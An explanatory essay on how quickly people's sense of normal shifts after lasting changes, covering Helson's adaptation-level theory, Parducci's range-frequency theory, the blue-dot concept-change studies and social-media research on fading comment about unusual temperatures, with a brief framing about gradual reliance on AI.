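# How quickly people get used to changed conditions, and what that means for noticing a gradual shift to AI

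## What does it mean for a changed condition to feel normal?

People judge present conditions against what they have experienced. When conditions change and stay changed, this standard usually shifts too, and the new conditions come to feel normal. Psychologists have studied this adjustment since the 1940s, first in perception and later in people's happiness after gains and losses. It concerns climate scientists and ecologists because people may not respond to a slow decline if they compare each year only with the few before it. The same worry applies to artificial intelligence, because people and institutions are handing tasks and decisions to AI systems a little at a time. Whether the public would notice the overall change depends partly on how fast its idea of normal shifts. Most of the evidence about that speed comes from outside AI, from weather, illness, bereavement, the COVID-19 pandemic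 and privacy.

Suppose a ski town's winters have averaged 0 °C for as long as anyone there remembers. One year the winter averages 4 °C. The slopes stay bare, the hotels are half empty, and everyone talks about the weather. The winters that follow average 4 °C too. By the sixth warm winter, hardly anyone mentions the warmth, although the average is still 4 °C.

A person's baseline, or reference point, is the level of a condition that they treat as normal and compare the present with. In the ski town, the baseline rose from 0 °C to somewhere near 4 °C. Renormalization is this shift of the baseline towards the changed conditions. As a result, residents would now find a 1 °C winter cold, though they would have called it mild ten years earlier.

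Something like this may have happened in the United States in the winter of 2018–19, which was often colder than the winters of 2011 to 2017 but warmer than the average for 1880 to 1929, particularly in the East and the Mountain West (Climate Central, 2019). Climate Central, an American group that reports on climate, counted 159 of 239 locations where people perceived more cold weeks than the winter really had, but the count seems to rest on temperature records and an assumed baseline, so it is better read as a prediction about perception. Experts face the same choice of baseline. The European heatwave of August 2003 looks extreme against a 30-year average, but *Decoding climate anomalies* (2026) shows that it looks unexceptional against the hot, dry years from 2018 to 2022.

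People in the ski town don't need to keep a figure in mind for warm winters to feel normal. Kahneman and Miller (1986) proposed in *Norm Theory* that an event brings its own comparisons to mind after it happens. It seems surprising if people can easily imagine it going differently, and normal if it mostly reminds them of similar events. In their example, a diner sees a guest at the next table wince on tasting the soup. If a second guest then stifles a cry over the same soup, the diner is not surprised, because the second event recalls the first. The sixth warm winter would likewise remind residents of the previous five, even if they had never made a forecast.

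Renormalization differs from habituation, in which the response to a stimulus weakens because the stimulus is repeated. *Habituation to pain*, a review of laboratory research, quotes a definition that excludes weakening caused by tired senses or muscles. The response can recover with time. Someone who no longer notices the night trains has habituated to them, but may still think the street is louder than a street should be.

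*Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) uses a prisoner in a seven-foot cell to show why a similar difference matters. At first he compares the cell with freedom, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. If his baseline then moves to the seven-foot cell, he is less miserable, and the extra two feet become worth fighting for. If he has instead become desensitized, so that he reacts less to everything, he will not bother to ask for them. In either case he has stopped complaining about the cell, but he would object strongly to a smaller one only if his baseline had moved. A public whose baseline has moved after one change may therefore still react to the next, provided the next is large enough to stand out from the new baseline.

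### Noticing, feeling and accepting

People in the ski town may be silent without being content. People can stop remarking on a condition while they still feel its effects, or stop feeling its effects while they still think it wrong. These responses may fade at different speeds, and researchers need different data to track each one.

Remarkability is how much comment a condition draws, and the simplest way to measure it is to count the comments. In *Using remarkability to define coastal flooding thresholds*, Moore and Obradovich (2020) used Twitter posts from counties along the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts to find the tide height in each county at which posts about flooding rose by 25%. In 22 counties that height was below the one at which the nearest official gauge records a minor flood, so residents were noticing floods that the gauge did not record. In Wilmington, North Carolina,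 by contrast, the gauge recorded a minor flood every four or five days, but the water reached only one small road through undeveloped land, and flooding that residents remarked on happened about once every two weeks.

Post counts pick up what matters to people, which a gauge cannot do. But Twitter users are only part of the population, and how they differ from the rest was unknown in this case. Also, as Moore and Obradovich point out, a flood that keeps coming back may draw fewer posts because it no longer surprises people. A falling count could therefore mean either that the floods are smaller or that people have got used to them.

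Hedonic adaptation is the return of people's feelings towards their earlier level after a lasting change. Researchers measure these feelings by asking people to rate their mood or satisfaction with life, scoring the words in their posts as positive or negative, or taking bodily measurements such as blood pressure. Whether people seem to have adapted can depend on the measure. Frederick and Loewenstein cite a study of widowed people who cried far less by the end of the first year but reported almost as much depression as before.

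Researchers can find out whether people accept a condition by asking them directly whether the practice is acceptable, whether the law should allow it, and whether they want it to stop. The answers may not match the other two responses. For example, many people think a little cheating on taxes is common and not worth remarking on, but still wrong.

The word "normal" blurs this last distinction. *Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2017) split 92 people into groups and asked about 20 quantities, such as daily hours of television. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. People put the average at four hours of television and the normal amount at around three. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Across all 20, the average had about twice the influence of the ideal on what people called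 normal. Bear and Knobe chose quantities where they expected the average and ideal to differ, so the exact ratio may not carry over to other topics. When a practice spreads, the average rises and raises what people call normal, but their ideals limit the rise. Someone who says a practice now seems normal is combining how common it is with how acceptable they find it, so survey researchers who want to tell these apart need to ask about each separately.

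There is evidence that people can comment less on a changed condition while it still affects their mood. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) found that when unusual temperatures kept recurring in American counties, comment on them faded in about five years, but the mood of social media posts stayed just as low.

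### Ways to state a speed

Studies report how quickly people adjust in several forms, which are more similar than they look. These invented figures for the ski town include one series for each form.

| Warm winter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature (°C) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Extra posts about the warmth | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
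| Baseline, if the past three winters count equally (°C) | 0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average mood out of 10 (7.0 before) | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The posts have a half-life of one year, since each winter brings half as many as the last. A half-life suits a response that shrinks by a steady proportion, quickly at first and then more slowly, never quite reaching zero. The model of adaptation that Frederick and Loewenstein describe as widely used behaves this way, because in each period the baseline closes a fixed share of the gap between itself and present conditions. In their worked example the share is one half, so once conditions settle at a constant level, the disappointment left over from an earlier good day runs −1, −0.5, −0.25 on successive days.

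In the next row, the baseline is the average over a window of past years, here the previous three winters. In the second warm winter, residents compare 4 °C with the average of 0, 0 and 4, which is 1.3 °C, so the winter still feels 2.7 degrees too warm. By the fourth warm winter, all three winters in the window are warm, and the warmth no longer feels strange.

A baseline with a half-life of one year has the same mean lag as one with a window of three years, even though the half-life sounds three times as fast. Mean lag is the average age of the experiences that make up a baseline, weighted by their influence. In the three-winter window, experiences that are one, two and three years old count equally, so the mean lag is two years. A baseline that closes half its gap every year gives last winter half of the weight, the winter before a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on, which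 also gives a mean lag of two years.

The mood ratings need a different measure, the time to full return. Mood is back at 7.0 in the fifth warm winter, four years after the first. This figure is the easiest to understand but probably the least reliable, because "back" means only that the survey can't detect a difference from the old level. A survey too small to distinguish 6.9 from 7.0 would show a full return a year early. The measure also works only if ratings return to their old level, and for some conditions they never do.

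### What can pass for renormalization

When people comment less on a condition or their ratings of it recover, their baseline may have moved, but other causes would produce the same curve in the ski town.

- The condition eases. Perhaps the later winters were only 2 °C above the old average. Frederick and Loewenstein argue that adaptation is well defined only if the response shrinks or holds steady while the condition stays constant or gets worse. If pollution doubles and people's rating of the air slips from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, nobody can tell whether they have adapted without knowing how far the rating would have slipped otherwise.
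- People learn to cope. The town buys snow cannons and the hotels sell walking holidays, so a warm winter does less damage and gives people less to talk about. Frederick and Loewenstein's example is a paralysed person who builds up arm strength and takes up Scrabble in place of tennis. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* makes the broader argument that the term covers a whole range of processes, among them coping strategies and features of a person's surroundings. A fall in complaints because of coping is good news in a way that a fall because of a moved baseline is not.
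- Different people answer. The ski instructors leave, and the newcomers never knew the snow. The town's average answer changes although no single resident's baseline has moved.
- The news moves on. The local paper printed photographs of bare slopes in the first winter and had other stories by the third. With fewer prompts, people post less, yet if someone asked them they might still say that the winter was odd.
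- People use the rating scale differently. After several bad years a resident may call a middling winter a 7 because it beats the last one. This is rescaling, and it can look like a change in feeling or hide one.

Better data can rule out some of these explanations. Temperature records show whether the condition eased, and a direct measure of harm helps to tell whether people are coping or their baseline has moved. Whether different people are answering depends on how a study picks its respondents.

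### How the studies are built

*Panel Surveys* (Lipps, 2021), a guide for social scientists, describes the main survey designs. In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample of people the same questions each time, so they learn how the population as a whole has changed, but not who changed. For example, a country's unemployment rate can hold steady for years while large numbers of people lose jobs and find them. In a panel survey, researchers go back to the same people, so they can see how each person's answers change.

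A study of a new highway, which Frederick and Loewenstein review, used both designs. The researcher interviewed one group of residents four months after the road opened and again at sixteen months. Their irritation at the noise did not fall, and the share who thought they would never get used to it rose from 30% to 52%. The researcher interviewed other residents only once, which guards against the risk that repeated questioning can change people's answers. Fewer than a third of those interviewed at four months mentioned the noise unprompted as something they disliked, compared with more than half of those interviewed at sixteen months. Neither design found any sign of adjustment.

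Panels also lose participants. Lipps notes that people whose lives are changing are more likely to drop out, and a study of adjustment needs those people most. Panels can also interview people too rarely to detect quick adjustment, so a yearly survey will miss any that is over in three months.

Many of the studies use fixed-effects regression, which compares each person or county with itself at other times. Lipps gives an invented example. Some people keep their jobs throughout, and their wellbeing runs 9, 8, 7 over three years. Others start at 8, lose their jobs, and then report 6 and 5. A researcher who surveyed both groups only after the job losses would find a 2-point difference and might attribute all of it to unemployment. But the people who lost their jobs were 1 point lower to begin with. Their wellbeing fell by 2 points in the year they became unemployed, while that of people who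 kept their jobs fell by 1, so unemployment accounts for 1 point. Fixed effects for each person remove the lower starting point and anything else about a person that stays constant, and fixed effects for each year remove the general decline.

The method discards much of the variation in the data. Fixed effects for each year remove everything that affects everyone in a study equally and at the same time. A researcher can use them to find out how fast baselines move when one county warms more than another. But if a chatbot became available to a whole country on the same day, and everyone's baseline moved together, the same regression would show no movement.

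## How do people set the standard by which they judge?

In the ski town, residents judged each winter against an average of earlier ones. From the 1930s to the 1970s, the American psychologist Harry Helson studied what goes into such an average and how much each part counts, starting with colour vision. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces the idea from there into the psychology of behaviour and eventually into economics.

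In his 1938 colour experiments, Helson sat people in light of a single colour and showed them papers that look grey in daylight. Under red light, pale papers looked red, dark papers looked blue-green, and papers of one shade in between still looked grey. Which shade looked grey depended on the background. Under the same lamp, the same medium-grey paper could look blue-green against white and red against black.

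Helson came to think that people judge most things this way, responding to how far a stimulus is from a neutral point. Their surroundings and past experience set this point, which he called the adaptation level.

### Helson's formula

Helson applied the idea to lifted weights in *Adaptation-Level as Frame of Reference for Prediction of Psychophysical Data* (1947). The next year he offered it as an account of frames of reference in general, and his book *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964) took it further still, into emotion and social judgement. The formula is:

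log A = p log S + q log B + r log R, with p + q + r = 1

A is the adaptation level, S the stimuli a person is attending to, B the background or a comparison stimulus, and R everything left over from past experience, which Helson called the residual. The weights p, q and r set how much each one counts. Averaging the logarithms gives a geometric mean, which suits senses that respond to ratios. The geometric mean of 100 g and 400 g is 200 g, because 200 is twice 100 and half of 400.

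Helson estimated the weights separately for each kind of judgement. According to *Methods of adaptation level* (2014), a study blog's summary of his procedure, the formula fitted judgements of brightness when the background had three-quarters of the weight and the samples on it had one-quarter.

In the weight experiments, people lifted two weights one after the other and put the second into one of nine categories, from "very, very light" to "very, very heavy". Helson didn't ask them to compare it with the first weight, and he cautioned them to judge each weight as it was. He still counted the first weight among the influences that set the adaptation level, and the theory predicts that a heavier first weight will make the second seem lighter.

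Here is an example with invented numbers. A clerk lifts a series of weights whose geometric mean is 200 g, so S is 200. Before each one she lifts a comparison weight, also 200 g, and the things she handled in the past averaged 200 g too. Let p be one-half and q and r one-quarter each. Her adaptation level is 200 g, and a 250 g weight feels a little heavy. Now the experimenter swaps the comparison weight for one of 800 g. Her adaptation level becomes 200^0.5 × 800^0.25 × 200^0.25, which is about 283 g. The same 250 g weight now feels light. (An ordinary average with the same weights would give 350 g. Extreme values pull less on a geometric mean.)

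Past experience shifts the standard in the same way. Suppose a furniture mover takes the clerk's place, the 200 g comparison weight is back on the table, and the things he usually lifts have a geometric mean of 3,200 g. His adaptation level is then 400 g. He and the clerk would disagree about how heavy a 300 g parcel feels, although they differ only in what they lifted beforehand.

### Which experiences count?

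The formula specifies how to combine experiences but not which ones to include. Helson tested this with very light anchors, which are extra weights that people lift between the weights they judge. When the judged weights ran from 200 g to 400 g, a 5 g anchor shifted the neutral point but a 0.5 g anchor did not. Bell and Baggett (1970), in *Minimally effective interpolated stimuli in weight discrimination*, suspected that the effort of raising an arm had masked the lighter anchor. They had 24 American soldiers hold out a hand, palm up, behind a screen, and placed on it medicine bottles filled with mercury to weigh 100 g to 300 g. Between bottles they laid a 0.5 g piece of cardboard on the same spot, and this did shift the soldiers' judgements.

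Neither result fits the formula taken literally. Going from a 5 g anchor to a 0.5 g anchor divides B by ten, so the neutral point should drop by a further fifth even if q is only 0.1. Helson's lighter anchor had no effect, and Bell and Baggett found no significant difference between the two. People seem to discount some experiences as irrelevant, and researchers have to find out which ones by experiment.

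Anchors can also shift judgements the opposite way from what Helson's theory predicts. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958), Muzafer Sherif and colleagues had people lift weights and rate them from 1 to 6 alongside anchors at least as heavy as the heaviest weight. Much heavier anchors made the weights seem lighter, as Helson would expect, but an anchor close to the heaviest weight drew ratings up towards it. So people exaggerate a large difference between a stimulus and their standard, but may overlook a small one.

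### Parducci's rival theory

Allen Parducci, a psychologist in California, agreed with Helson that people judge by context but doubted that they use an average. In his range-frequency theory (1965), a judgement is a compromise between two positions. The range value is how far a stimulus lies along the way from the lowest to the highest that the person has in mind. The frequency value is its rank among them, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest:

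judgement = w × range value + (1 − w) × frequency value

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and one-half is a convenient choice for an example.

To tell the theories apart, an experimenter needs two contexts with the same average in which the same stimulus has different ranks. For example, imagine a week of evening noise on each of two streets. Decibels are already logarithms, so Helson's geometric mean is the ordinary average of the decibel figures. Suppose residents judge how loud a 65 dB evening seems by comparing it only with that week's evenings.

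| | Noise on seven evenings (dB) | Average | Range value of 65 dB | Frequency value of 65 dB | Parducci's judgement (w = ½) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mill Lane | 40, 55, 60, 60, 60, 65, 80 | 60 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Station Road | 40, 40, 45, 65, 75, 75, 80 | 60 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

In Helson's theory, the neutral point is 60 dB on both streets, so 65 dB should seem slightly loud on both. In Parducci's theory, 65 dB should seem louder on Mill Lane, where five of the other six evenings are quieter, than on Station Road, where only three are. Many experiments have changed how often each stimulus appears while keeping the mean fixed, and in many of them rank affected judgements. This is the main reason for preferring Parducci's theory, at least for ratings on a scale.

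The two theories predict different changes in the baseline over years. If people judge against an average, each new warm winter shifts the baseline a little and old cold winters gradually lose influence. If they judge against a range, the coldest winter a resident can remember sets one end of the scale. That memory could keep a 4 °C winter looking warm for a long time, and the judgement could then change abruptly once the resident forgot the cold winter or stopped thinking it relevant. Neither theory includes a rule for when people forget.

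Helson's version also has the strange consequence that people will feel neutral on average, whatever their lives are like. If they judge everything by its distance from the average of their experience, the distances above and below cancel out. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell borrowed from Helson when they proposed the hedonic treadmill in 1971, in a collection of papers about his theory. In Parducci's theory, by contrast, someone whose days are mostly good, with a rare terrible one, can judge them as better than neutral on average, because most of the days are near the top of the range.

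### Does the sensation change, or only the word?

S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist who measured how sensations grow with physical quantities, thought that Helson had confused changes in sensation with the way people use words. In *Adaptation-Level vs. the Relativity of Judgment* (1958) he accepted that the senses adapt, as eyes do in a dark room. But words such as "heavy" and "large" are relative by nature. People speak of a large mouse and a small elephant without seeing the mouse as the bigger animal. When the clerk calls the 300 g parcel heavy and the mover calls it light, it may feel the same to both. They may simply be using "heavy" to mean "heavy for the sort of thing I lift".

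This objection mostly doesn't apply to Helson's grey papers, since a paper that turns from blue-green to red looks different whatever people call it. It does apply to his experiments with lifted weights, where his only data were the categories people chose.

One way to test Stevens's claim is to have people answer in units whose meaning the experiment can't change. David Krantz and Donald Campbell did this in *Separating perceptual and linguistic effects of context shifts upon absolute judgments* (1961), asking some people to estimate the lengths of lines in inches and others to rate them on a relative scale. The context shifted the estimates in inches, but less than it shifted the relative ratings. So Stevens was probably right about only part of the effect, although a defender could reply that a person's idea of an inch can drift too. The same dispute arises over surveys of happiness, where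 the problem is called rescaling or, in Shane Frederick's term, scale norming.

For some purposes, it matters less than it may seem whether people's sensations have changed or only how they apply a word. When a person has to decide whether something is a threat, or whether to allow it, a change in how they apply the word is enough on its own to change what happens next.

### A standard that moves within an hour

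The best-known recent experiments on shifting standards use decisions of this kind. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students a long series of coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ranged in small steps from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, the share was also half for the first 200 dots, then fell to 40%, 28%, 16% and finally 6%, where it stayed from the 351st dot onwards.

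Students in the steady group called the same colours blue at the end as at the start, but those in the other group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues, who ran seven studies, named this prevalence-induced concept change. As examples of a concept become rarer, people widen the concept to include cases they used to leave out.

| Study | What students judged | Students analysed | Judgements each | What the study added |
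| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Is the dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | The basic effect |
| 2 | Is the dot blue? | 39 | 1,000 | A warning that blue dots would become rarer |
| 3 | Is the dot blue? | 91 | 800 | An instruction to be consistent, with or without a bonus |
| 4 | Is the dot blue? | 37 | 800 | A sudden drop from 50% to 6% |
| 5 | Is the dot blue? | 22 | 1,000 | A rise from 6% to 50% |
| 6 | Is the face a threat? | 48 | 800 | Computer-generated faces |
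| 7 | Should researchers be allowed to run this experiment? | 84 | 240 | Written proposals |

Helson and Parducci would both expect the basic effect. In Helson's account, the average colour moves towards purple as blue dots become rarer, so a dot from the middle of the range falls on the blue side of the average. In Parducci's, the range stays the same but the middle dot's rank rises. It outranks about half of the other dots when half are blue, and about 94% of them when 6% are blue. With w at one-half, the predicted judgement of that dot on the scale from purple to blue rises from 0.50 to 0.72.

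Students in Study 2 were explicitly warned about the change, and their concept still widened. In Study 3, some students were told to do their best to answer the same way if they saw a dot again. Others were also told that the five most consistent people would each get $10. Compared with students who had no instruction, the estimated shift was about a quarter larger with the instruction alone and about 30% smaller when the bonus was added. Each group had only about 23 students, so the differences between groups are less certain than the finding that all of them shifted.

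In Study 4, a sudden drop in the share of blue dots shifted students' judgments nearly as much as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common in Study 5, the effect reversed, and students stopped calling some dots blue that they had previously called blue.

Study 7 comes closest to testing how people judge what is acceptable. Levari and colleagues wrote several hundred short proposals for experiments on people and had online raters score how acceptable each one was. Students then acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 of them. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. At first a third of the proposals were clearly unethical. When that share fell to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

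So a standard of right and wrong shifted in about an hour or less, and it became stricter. People who worry about slow decline fear the opposite, that people will accept more bad practices as those practices spread. Study 5 suggests that this could happen, but it tested only judgments of the colour blue, and Levari and colleagues did not run the ethics study in reverse. All the students also came from one university, and they judged stimuli that an experimenter had already placed on a single scale, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

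### Why the concept widens, and when it narrows

The blue-dot result surprised researchers who study searching, because they usually find the reverse. When targets are rare, airport screeners and radiologists miss more of them and call fewer doubtful items targets. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the difference depended on whether people are told if they were right. Each online participant judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without it. In both runs, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200 dots.

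Without feedback, the 51 people in the analysis called more dots blue once blue was rare, as the Harvard students had. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave a similar result, except that people who had the feedback run first did not widen the concept at all in the next run. The standard they had learned held for several hundred more judgements.

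Lyu and colleagues explain this by what people can keep track of. Without feedback, people notice that they are answering "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and they become stricter. If this is right, the students may have been trying to keep their rate of "blue" answers steady rather than comparing each dot with an average of past dots. It would also mean that a standard is more likely to drift when people don't learn whether their judgements were correct. People usually get no such feedback when they judge whether something is acceptable, because there is rarely a known correct answer to check against.

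Stevens's question also applies to the dots. Lyu and colleagues found that people's ability to tell the two halves of the colour range apart stayed largely unchanged, while the point at which they started saying "blue" moved. This fits Stevens, who would say that only the use of the word had changed. But it is also consistent with a change in perception, because people would have told the dots apart just as well if every dot had come to look slightly bluer.

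*The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes a test that didn't require people to call anything blue. After two experiments that replicated the blue-dot shift, the researchers asked people how similar stimuli were and used the answers to estimate how far apart each pair seemed. In one condition the two categories were equally common, and in the other 90% of the stimuli came from one of them. The estimated distances differed between the conditions. This is some evidence that the shift involves more than how people use words, but the abstract gives too little detail to settle the matter.

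### From trials to years

According to the same abstract, range-frequency theory and a rival model can both predict the size and time course of the blue-dot shift, but time here is measured in number of dots. Helson's formula does not include time. The residual R combines everything a person experienced before the present, whether last week or thirty years ago, and r is the weight given to all of it. Two people could have the same R and r even if one had spent a month in a new place and the other a decade. To get a speed from the formula, a researcher has to add a rule for how R changes, such as the ski town's three-year window or a half-life.

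Some later models do include such a rule. In *The Dynamics of Scaling*, Petrov and Anderson propose that people remember a set of standards, pick one that is similar to the present stimulus or that they used recently, and adjust from there. Each judgement then updates the standards a little, and researchers can measure the rate of change per judgement in a laboratory.

Turning that rate into years requires knowing what counts as one judgement outside the laboratory. In the sudden version of the blue-dot study, students saw 600 more dots after the drop, and their standard had moved by the last 200. If one day of winter weather counts as one dot, 600 dots are almost seven winters of 90 days. If residents judge the weather every time they step outside, they could make 600 judgements in a single winter. If they judge each winter as a whole, 600 judgements would take 600 years. The estimate of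 almost seven winters is close to the five years or so in which comment on unusual temperatures faded in American counties, but neither Helson's theory nor Parducci's gives a reason to count by days, so the rate has to be measured in people living through changed conditions.

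## How quickly do unusual temperatures stop being remarked on?

Moore and colleagues measured this rate using Americans' Twitter posts about the weather. Between March 2014 and November 2016, 12.8 million users in the continental United States sent 2.18 billion posts with a location. The researchers counted a post as about weather if it contained any word from a fixed list, and checked 6,000 posts by hand to see how well the list worked. Then they added up the weather posts for each county and week. They chose weeks because people plausibly have some idea of what the end of March or the middle of November is usually like.

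They matched each county and week to its temperature, then compared that with the average for the same county and week of the year in 1981–1990, the first ten years in their temperature records. The difference is that week's anomaly. A county whose second week of January averaged 2 °C in 1981–1990 and −1 °C in 2015 had an anomaly of −3 °C that week. The 1981–1990 average is only a fixed reference point, and the method doesn't assume that anyone remembers the 1980s.

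### How the study separates old weather from new

Two counties in the same state, Ash and Birch, might both have a January week 3 °C colder than it was in the 1980s. In Ash County this is the first year the week has been that cold, while in Birch County it is the sixth in a row. If people in Ash County now post more about the weather than people in Birch County, beyond the usual difference between the two, the likely reason is that people in Birch County have got used to the cold.

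Moore and colleagues made comparisons like this across the whole country with a regression, which in words is:

log(weather posts) = effect of this year's anomaly + effects of the anomalies in the same week of earlier years + controls + county effect + state-by-month effect + year effect

The controls are rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users. The county and year fixed effects remove lasting differences between counties and changes common to the whole country. The state-by-month effect removes each state's usual seasonal pattern, such as what Californians usually post in December. The remaining variation comes from the uneven shift in temperatures since the 1980s. Some counties have warmed more than others, and within a county one part of the year may have warmed while another cooled.

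This is a distributed lag model, which covers 15 years of each county's history and gives each past year its own effect on how much people post about the weather now. As an invented example, suppose a −3 °C week raises weather posts by 10% where nothing like it has happened before, and the same anomaly two, three or four years ago lowers them by 2% for each year it occurred. A county that had the cold in all three years would then post only 4% more than usual. The increase disappears if the reductions from past years add up to as much as the current year's effect.

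The researchers ran this model separately on the coldest quarter of the data, where the usual weekly maximum was below 13.6 °C, and the hottest quarter, where it was above 28.3 °C. In the hot quarter they kept only weeks with relative humidity above 80%, because humid heat is harder on the body.

### Five years, or eight?

People comment more on weather when it is unusual for the place and season than when it is typical. When the usual temperature is about 22 °C, unusual warmth and unusual cold draw equal comment. When it is much lower or higher, people mostly remark on weather that is more extreme than usual, such as very cold weeks in winter and very hot weeks in summer. They post less about the weather in mild winter weeks, though a ski town that depends on the cold would be an exception.

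In the cold quarter, a −3 °C anomaly drew extra comment at first, but not in counties that had experienced it for more than five years in a row. Cold weeks between two and eight years earlier accounted for the decline. Past mild winters cancelled the effect of mild winter weeks on comment in the same way. In the hot and humid quarter, comment on a +3 °C anomaly faded even sooner, but the estimates are less precise because the sample is smaller. When the researchers added drier places to the hot sample, the initial effect shrank and the margins of error grew. They suggest that humidity affects how people experience heat, or that air conditioning protects people in states such as Texas and Arizona.

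Moore gave a slightly different timetable in Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* (2019). She said that people start to remark less on unusual temperatures when they occur two years in a row, and that the decline is complete after eight years. The two timetables are compatible if most of the decline happens in the first five years and the rest is too small to detect.

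Last year's weather doesn't seem to count, which is odd because most models of a moving baseline, including the half-life in the ski town, give the most weight to the most recent experience. The method may partly explain this result. The model requires the effects to change smoothly from one year to the next. Cold this year raises comment and cold two years ago lowers it, so the estimated effect has to pass through zero somewhere in between, roughly at last year. The finding that weather from two to four years ago matters most is therefore more reliable than the finding that last year's doesn't matter.

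### From lag effects to a baseline

Moore and colleagues turned these estimates into a rule for what people expect, which they call a learning model. The baseline for a given week is a weighted sum of the anomalies in the same week two to eight years earlier:

baseline = w₂ × (anomaly 2 years ago) + w₃ × (anomaly 3 years ago) + … + w₈ × (anomaly 8 years ago)

Each year's weight is its estimated effect divided by the sum of the effects for all seven years. The researchers used the effects from the cold quarter because those were more precise and implied slower learning. If people get used to heat faster than that, the true baseline shifts faster than it does in the model.

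The table applies the rule to the ski town with invented weights that roughly follow the published pattern: 0.20 for each of years two to four, then 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Warm winter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature (°C) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Baseline (°C) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
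| Warmer than expected by (°C) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

By the sixth warm winter, three-quarters of the surprise is gone. The mean lag is a little over four years with these weights and would be five with equal weights, so the true figure is probably somewhat below five.

Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one, so the baseline always catches up completely after eight years of steady conditions. The regression didn't impose this. Its estimates could have implied that some extra comment never faded, and the learning model would not have shown it.

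### Why a much hotter century might feel ordinary

The researchers next applied the learning model to 40 climate simulations of the continental United States up to 2100. The simulations share one high-emissions scenario (RCP 8.5) and differ only in natural ups and downs. The warming becomes very large relative to 1981–2010, but relative to a baseline that keeps moving, years are typically only slightly warmer than expected, and on average 26% are cooler.

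People may notice little of the warming because their baseline for normal temperatures is never more than a few years behind. At half a degree of warming per decade (a round number for illustration), a lag of about four years leaves a gap of only 0.2 °C. Moore and colleagues conclude that the warming people notice may not be clearly distinguishable from zero at any time this century.

In a stable climate, about half of all years would be cooler than expected. If only 26% are cooler, someone keeping count would eventually notice that about three years in four are warmer than expected. But few people keep count, and nobody experiences the average temperature of a whole country over a whole year. Local weekly temperatures vary far more. If a typical week differs from expectation by about 4 °C, a 0.2 °C gap means that about 48% of weeks would feel cooler than expected. Someone who still judged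 by the old climate after 4 °C of warming would find only 16% of weeks cool. So the projection is probably more convincing for the ordinary experience of weather than the 26% figure suggests.

The projection also applies a result about moderate cold to temperatures that nobody in the data has experienced. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people may respond differently once heat reaches the limits of what the body can bear. People could then find the heat impossible to ignore even if their sense of normal temperatures keeps shifting.

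### Does mood adjust too?

When people comment less on the cold, they may have learned to live with it, or they may only have stopped being surprised. To tell these apart, the researchers used two standard word-scoring programs to measure the mood of posts that contained no weather words, so that a complaint about the cold would not itself count as low mood. *Weather impacts expressed sentiment* (Baylis, Obradovich and colleagues, 2017) had already applied this approach to 3.5 billion Facebook and Twitter posts from 2009 to 2016. People wrote more negatively in hot, cold, wet, humid and cloudy weather, even when posts about the weather were left out.

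Moore and colleagues ran the same lag model with mood in place of comment. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks made posts more negative, and the effect persisted after five to ten years of repeated exposure. If people had found ways to make the weather less unpleasant, their mood should have recovered as they remarked on it less. Moore and colleagues concluded that people's expectations had changed without reducing their discomfort, which they call social normalization without adaptation. In the terms used earlier, the baseline moved but there was no hedonic adaptation.

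They found no evidence of recovery, which is weaker than evidence that no recovery happened. A small improvement could fall within the margins of error. Programs that score words are also a crude measure of mood, and a county's average can't show whether some residents adjusted while others got worse.

Young, Arthur and Williams (2024), in *The Language of Weather*, analysed 401,160 British posts from 2021 that contained the word "weather". They compared the north of the country with the south, measuring each day's temperature relative to the previous ten years in the same place. In raw degrees, northerners' mood peaked at a lower temperature and varied more with temperature. After the researchers adjusted for local climate and for northerners' stronger language, the two regions' mood curves nearly matched, and the correlation between them rose from 0.776 to 0.928. In both regions people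 were happiest on days about 1.5 standard deviations warmer than the local average. Mood turned negative beyond two standard deviations, which is 22.4 °C in Glasgow and 27.9 °C in London.

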